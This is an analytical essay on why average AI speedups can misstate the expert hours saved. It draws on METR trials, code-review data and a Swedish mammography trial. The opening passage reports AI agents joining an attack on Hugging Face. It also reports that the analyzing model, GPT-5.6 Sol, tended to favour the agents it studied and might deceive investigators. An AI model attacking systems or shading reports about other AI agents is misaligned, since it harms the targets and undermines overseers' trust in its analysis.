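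The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents sorted the messages by topic, searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The investigators themselves read many messages and parts of many transcripts. The agents had chosen most of those parts, but the investigators picked some at random, and OpenAI's researchers had pointed out others.

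They also tried to spot-check the AI's conclusions, but this was difficult because a message or line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context, and the AI had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says that in practice the investigators had to defer substantially to the AI. For instance, they did not have time to carefully inspect how it had classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack.

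METR reports three limits of working this way.

- *Undetected errors.* The investigators found several mistakes only after some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. One search of all the transcripts also missed several instances of the behavior it was looking for.
- *Bias.* GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summaries may therefore have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.
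- *Possible deception.* About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that was now analyzing it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

Some of the most valuable checks needed no special knowledge of AI misbehavior. Early on, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the source of only three. OpenAI found six in a more thorough search.

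OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts, and the investigators substantially revised their report. When they repeated the check, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. The experts' understanding of an unprecedented event changed because they asked whether their sample was complete, which is a routine question for anyone who works with data.

METR says AI let investigators understand the incident "dramatically faster", and that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without it. This is evidence against the claim that AI saves experts little time on unprecedented work. But the comparison is with reading all the material, which nobody would have done. Without AI, the investigators would probably have spent the same six days on a small sample and learned less, so AI may have widened coverage more than it reduced expert hours.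 METR also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors.

The time savings may also have come mainly from the more routine judgments, such as whether a message was a question or which project it belonged to. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or how OpenAI could correct it. METR has said a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

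## Why average speedups can misstate the expert hours saved

According to premise 4, published speedups are averages over mostly routine tasks. To see how such an average could mislead, suppose experts make 900 routine judgments that take 15 minutes each and 100 frontier judgments that take five hours each. Suppose also that an AI assistant cuts the time for routine judgments by 60% and for frontier judgments by 10%.

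| | Routine | Frontier | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hours without the assistant | 225 | 500 | 725 |
| Hours with the assistant | 90 | 450 | 540 |
| Hours saved | 135 | 50 | 185 |
| Share of hours saved | 60% | 10% | 25.5% |

The average saving per judgment is 55%, because nine in ten judgments are routine. But the experts save only 25.5% of their hours, because frontier judgments take up more than two thirds of their time. The 25.5% is an *hours-weighted average*, which counts each judgment in proportion to the time it takes. A manager who relied on the 55% would budget about 326 hours for work that takes 540.

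Averaging speeds instead of savings exaggerates the benefit further. With the assistant, the experts are 2.5 times as fast on routine judgments and 1.1 times as fast on frontier ones. The average across all judgments is about 2.4 times as fast, but the experts finish the whole workload only 1.34 times as fast.

For any workload, let *t* be the time a judgment takes without assistance and *s* the share of that time the assistant saves. With bars for averages over all judgments, the hours-weighted saving is

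$$\bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,t)}{\bar{t}}$$

Longer judgments tend to have smaller savings here, so the covariance is negative and the second term is −29.5 percentage points. If the assistant helped more with long judgments than with short ones, the average per judgment would understate the hours saved.

An assistant that helps only with routine work can't speed up the total much. Even if it cut the time for routine judgments to zero, but saved no time on frontier ones, 500 of the original 725 hours would remain, and the experts would finish only 1.45 times as fast as without AI. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

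### Small savings on long judgments

By the same arithmetic, a smaller percentage saving on frontier work can free as many hours as a larger one on routine work. Saving 27% of the 500 frontier hours would free 135 hours, the same as saving 60% of the 225 routine hours. Each percentage point saved frees 5 hours of frontier work but only 2.25 hours of routine work.

Suppose a developer can either raise the routine saving from 60% to 70%, which would free another 22.5 expert hours, or raise the frontier saving from 10% to 20%, which would free another 50. The routine improvement would raise the average saving per judgment by nine percentage points, and the frontier improvement would raise it by only one. A developer who tried to maximize that average would therefore choose the routine improvement, even though it frees less than half as much expert time.

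### Which tasks end up in the data

An average can also mislead because of the tasks it leaves out. Short tasks with known answers are easier to study. In this example, a frontier judgment takes twenty times as long to observe as a routine one, and without a known answer, researchers can't tell whether a faster reviewer was also right.

In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023)). Those with Copilot were 56% faster. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the task came with automatic tests and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. The result is weak evidence about work without those advantages.

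Data on everyday use have a different problem, because people tend to use an assistant where they expect it to help. METR (2026), describing a survey of AI use, notes that evidence from broad deployment is plentiful but typically suffers from selection effects. Suppose the experts use the assistant for only 20 of the 100 frontier judgments, where it halves the time, and do the other 80 alone. They save 10% of their frontier hours, as before. But an analyst who looked only at the judgments made with the assistant would put the frontier saving at 50%.

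Automation also changes which cases reach the experts. If an automated checker took over all 900 routine judgments, the experts' average time per judgment would rise from about 44 minutes to five hours. The assistant's average saving per judgment would fall from 55% to 10%, even though it would be no worse at any of the remaining judgments. An average from before the change would therefore be a poor guide to staffing afterwards.

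### Two trials with experienced programmers

In the 2025 trial, 16 programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues at METR randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Averages based on people's own estimates of time saved may therefore be badly wrong.

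The main estimate uses the logarithms of the task times, so a twenty-minute task counts as much as a two-hour one. By the raw ratio of average times, which gives longer tasks more weight, the slowdown is 34%. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks assigned to AI being slightly harder by chance.

The slowdown seemed to be larger on tasks the programmers rated as familiar and smaller where they needed to look things up. One programmer had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically on events such as saving a change, and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of the code, thought that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" on it. The trial was too small to compare such groups of tasks reliably. Plenty of online material also explains Git hooks, so that example is evidence about personal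 inexperience rather than about work that is new to everyone.

The models in that trial are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

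Selection probably made these savings look too small. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit and an unreliable measure of its size.

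Leaving a single task out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one twenty-hour task that AI would cut to two hours. If the programmer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is 4%, even though AI would save 49% of the hours across all ten tasks.

This challenges the assumption that AI always helps least with the most demanding work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial writes that he held back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because small, well-defined tasks seemed to suit the study better. But these were programmers' expectations, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong.

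Both trials measured the time taken to produce code, not to review it. The first included time spent on revisions a reviewer requested, but not the reviewer's own time. If writing a change takes four hours and reviewing it takes one, halving the writing time saves 40% of the total rather than 50%. If the author then uses the two saved hours to write a second change, the reviewer has twice as much to read.

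### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code.

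The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but AI caused only part of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI use had raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain.

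| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per reviewer doubled. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Reviewers thus handled the extra code mostly by approving more of it without comment or leaving it to automated reviewers.

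This doesn't prove that review got worse, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss many defects and later maintenance problems.

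Other studies also find that much AI-assisted code gets little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it may take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. AI-written changes did take about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, but much of the extra time may have been spent waiting rather than reading.

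An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. At the same company, output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. The older code may depend more on unwritten knowledge, but it also uses older technology, so age alone may not be the cause. As in the METR trials, these figures measure writing code.

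### Moving saved hours to hard cases

The main reply to the argument is that experts can spend the hours they save on routine work on frontier work instead. In the example, the assistant frees 185 hours, and a frontier judgment takes 4.5 hours with its help. If the same experts do both kinds of work, they can use the freed hours to make 41 more frontier judgments. An assistant that saves only 10% of the time on each frontier judgment could therefore let them do 41% more frontier work, if there is more to do.

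Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how this could work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, an image-analysis system scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

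*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. The latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), adds two years of follow-up on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

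| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. So AI saved a lot of expert effort without the loss of accuracy that might have made the saving worthless.

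Most of the saving came from routine cases. The number of consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult scan together, did not fall. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted readings but did not measure time. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that rate, the full trial saved about 970 hours.

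The count includes two readings for each consensus meeting, each counted the same as an ordinary reading. If consensus readings took ten minutes instead of just over one, the radiologists would have saved about 34% of their time rather than 44%. The difference is smaller than in the earlier example because routine readings make up most of the hours as well as most of the cases. Where this is true, an average per judgment can be a reasonable guide to total hours, even if it is a poor guide to the difficult cases.

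Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists could spend the saved time on more complex tasks with patients, but the trial didn't track whether they did. Savings also vary between programs. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI-assisted reading cut the reading workload by 33.5% in Denmark, and stresses that the benefit depends on the tool and how clinics use it.

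Sorting worked well in the Swedish trial because the risk scores predicted cancer well. In Lång and colleagues' analysis, the 1.2% of scans with the highest scores contained 56% of the cancers that AI-supported screening found, while the 30,464 scans with scores from 1 to 7 contained only six cancers. The system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. Nobody has a comparable collection of proofs that rest on a new method, so sorting such proofs by risk would probably be much less reliable.

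### When the hours don't transfer

Reviewers can't spend the hours they save on frontier work if they lack the necessary expertise. Suppose generalists make the 900 routine judgments and specialists make the 100 frontier ones. The generalists save 135 hours but can't use them to evaluate a new proof method. The specialists save 50 hours, enough for 11 more frontier judgments, whereas the combined 185 hours would be enough for 41. The 25.5% average is correct for the whole organization, but the specialists save only 10% of their time.

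Real organizations fall between these extremes. The radiologists in the Swedish trial could probably move to many other breast-imaging tasks, but not to an unfamiliar branch of medicine. A mathematics journal has less flexibility because its referees work for different universities. If an assistant saves 500 referees 15 minutes each, the editor can't turn those 125 hours into a month of work by the one person who understands a particular proof.

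An organization may also use the saved time for something else. The software company's developers produced more code, which gave reviewers more to check. A hospital or publisher might cut staff instead. Each choice could be reasonable, but whether time saved on routine work helps with frontier work depends on how people use it.

The transfer could also weaken over the long term. If junior reviewers develop expertise partly by handling routine cases, automating those cases could leave fewer experts for frontier work. In the Swedish trial, only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read scans without a second reader. This rule excluded just one of the 16 radiologists, but it shows that a reader's experience can matter more when there is no second reader.

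### More accurate judgments in the same time

An average speedup can also understate an assistant's value. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, describes an experiment in which readers detected 86% of cancers with AI and 83% without it, and correctly cleared 79% of cancer-free cases with AI and 77% without it. They took about two and a half minutes per case either way, so measuring time alone would have shown no benefit.

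We can express such a gain in hours by asking how long an unaided expert would need to reach the same accuracy. Suppose a referee finds half of the errors in a frontier proof in five hours. With an assistant, she still takes five hours but finds 60%. If she would need seven hours to find 60% alone, the assistant has saved two hours out of seven, or 29%, although her measured time did not change. The same comparison would reduce the estimated saving from an assistant that made people faster but less accurate, as GPT-4 did for the consultants on one task.

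Few studies could make this comparison, because it requires data on how an expert's accuracy improves with more time. METR took a simpler approach in its survey, asking people separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. Both answers are still people's own estimates.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between cases. Hernström and colleagues found that AI-supported screening detected more invasive cancers of the most common type (204 compared with 155) but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a less common type that can be hard to see. The lobular difference could easily be due to chance, and detection of the other uncommon invasive types rose from 22 to 35, so these results don't clearly show that AI helps less with rare cases.

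### Timing experts on routine and frontier work

We know of no study that measures how much time AI saves expert reviewers on routine and frontier work separately. The closest evidence we know of comes from other kinds of work. In customer support, the assistant saved about as much time on the rarest topics as on the most common ones. The METR trial compared familiar and unfamiliar programming tasks, and the software company's data compare old and new code. None of these studies timed experts judging someone else's frontier work.

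A trial could use unpublished proofs and papers for which specialists had already established the answers, taking as much time as they needed. It would also include routine work from the same fields. The researchers would need to rate rarity, specialization, precedent and difficulty separately, because a small time saving on frontier papers might otherwise just reflect their difficulty.

Each expert would judge some items with the assistant and some without it, in random order. To avoid METR's selection problem, the researchers would choose the items rather than letting the experts decide which to submit. They would pay experts enough to accept long tasks without AI, and would report how often experts refused or gave up. Some items should take days, because a two-hour limit would exclude much of the work the argument is about.

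The researchers would count all the expert time each judgment required, including time spent checking false alarms and any second review. They would exclude time when an expert did something else while the assistant was running, though some of METR's programmers found that time hard to separate. They would also score every judgment for accuracy. To calculate an hours-weighted average, they would need time records from real journals or companies, since a trial with equal numbers of routine and frontier items wouldn't match actual workloads.

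A fairly small trial could test the main claim. Suppose that about two thirds of the times for each kind of judgment fall within a factor of 1.8 of the typical time, and that the true savings are 10% for frontier judgments and 60% for the others, as in the example. A simple calculation suggests that about 70 judgments, half of them frontier, would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take less than 200 expert hours, compared with almost 500 in METR's first trial. Under the same assumptions, showing that the 10% frontier saving is greater than zero would take about 1,000 frontier judgments and nearly 5,000 expert hours.
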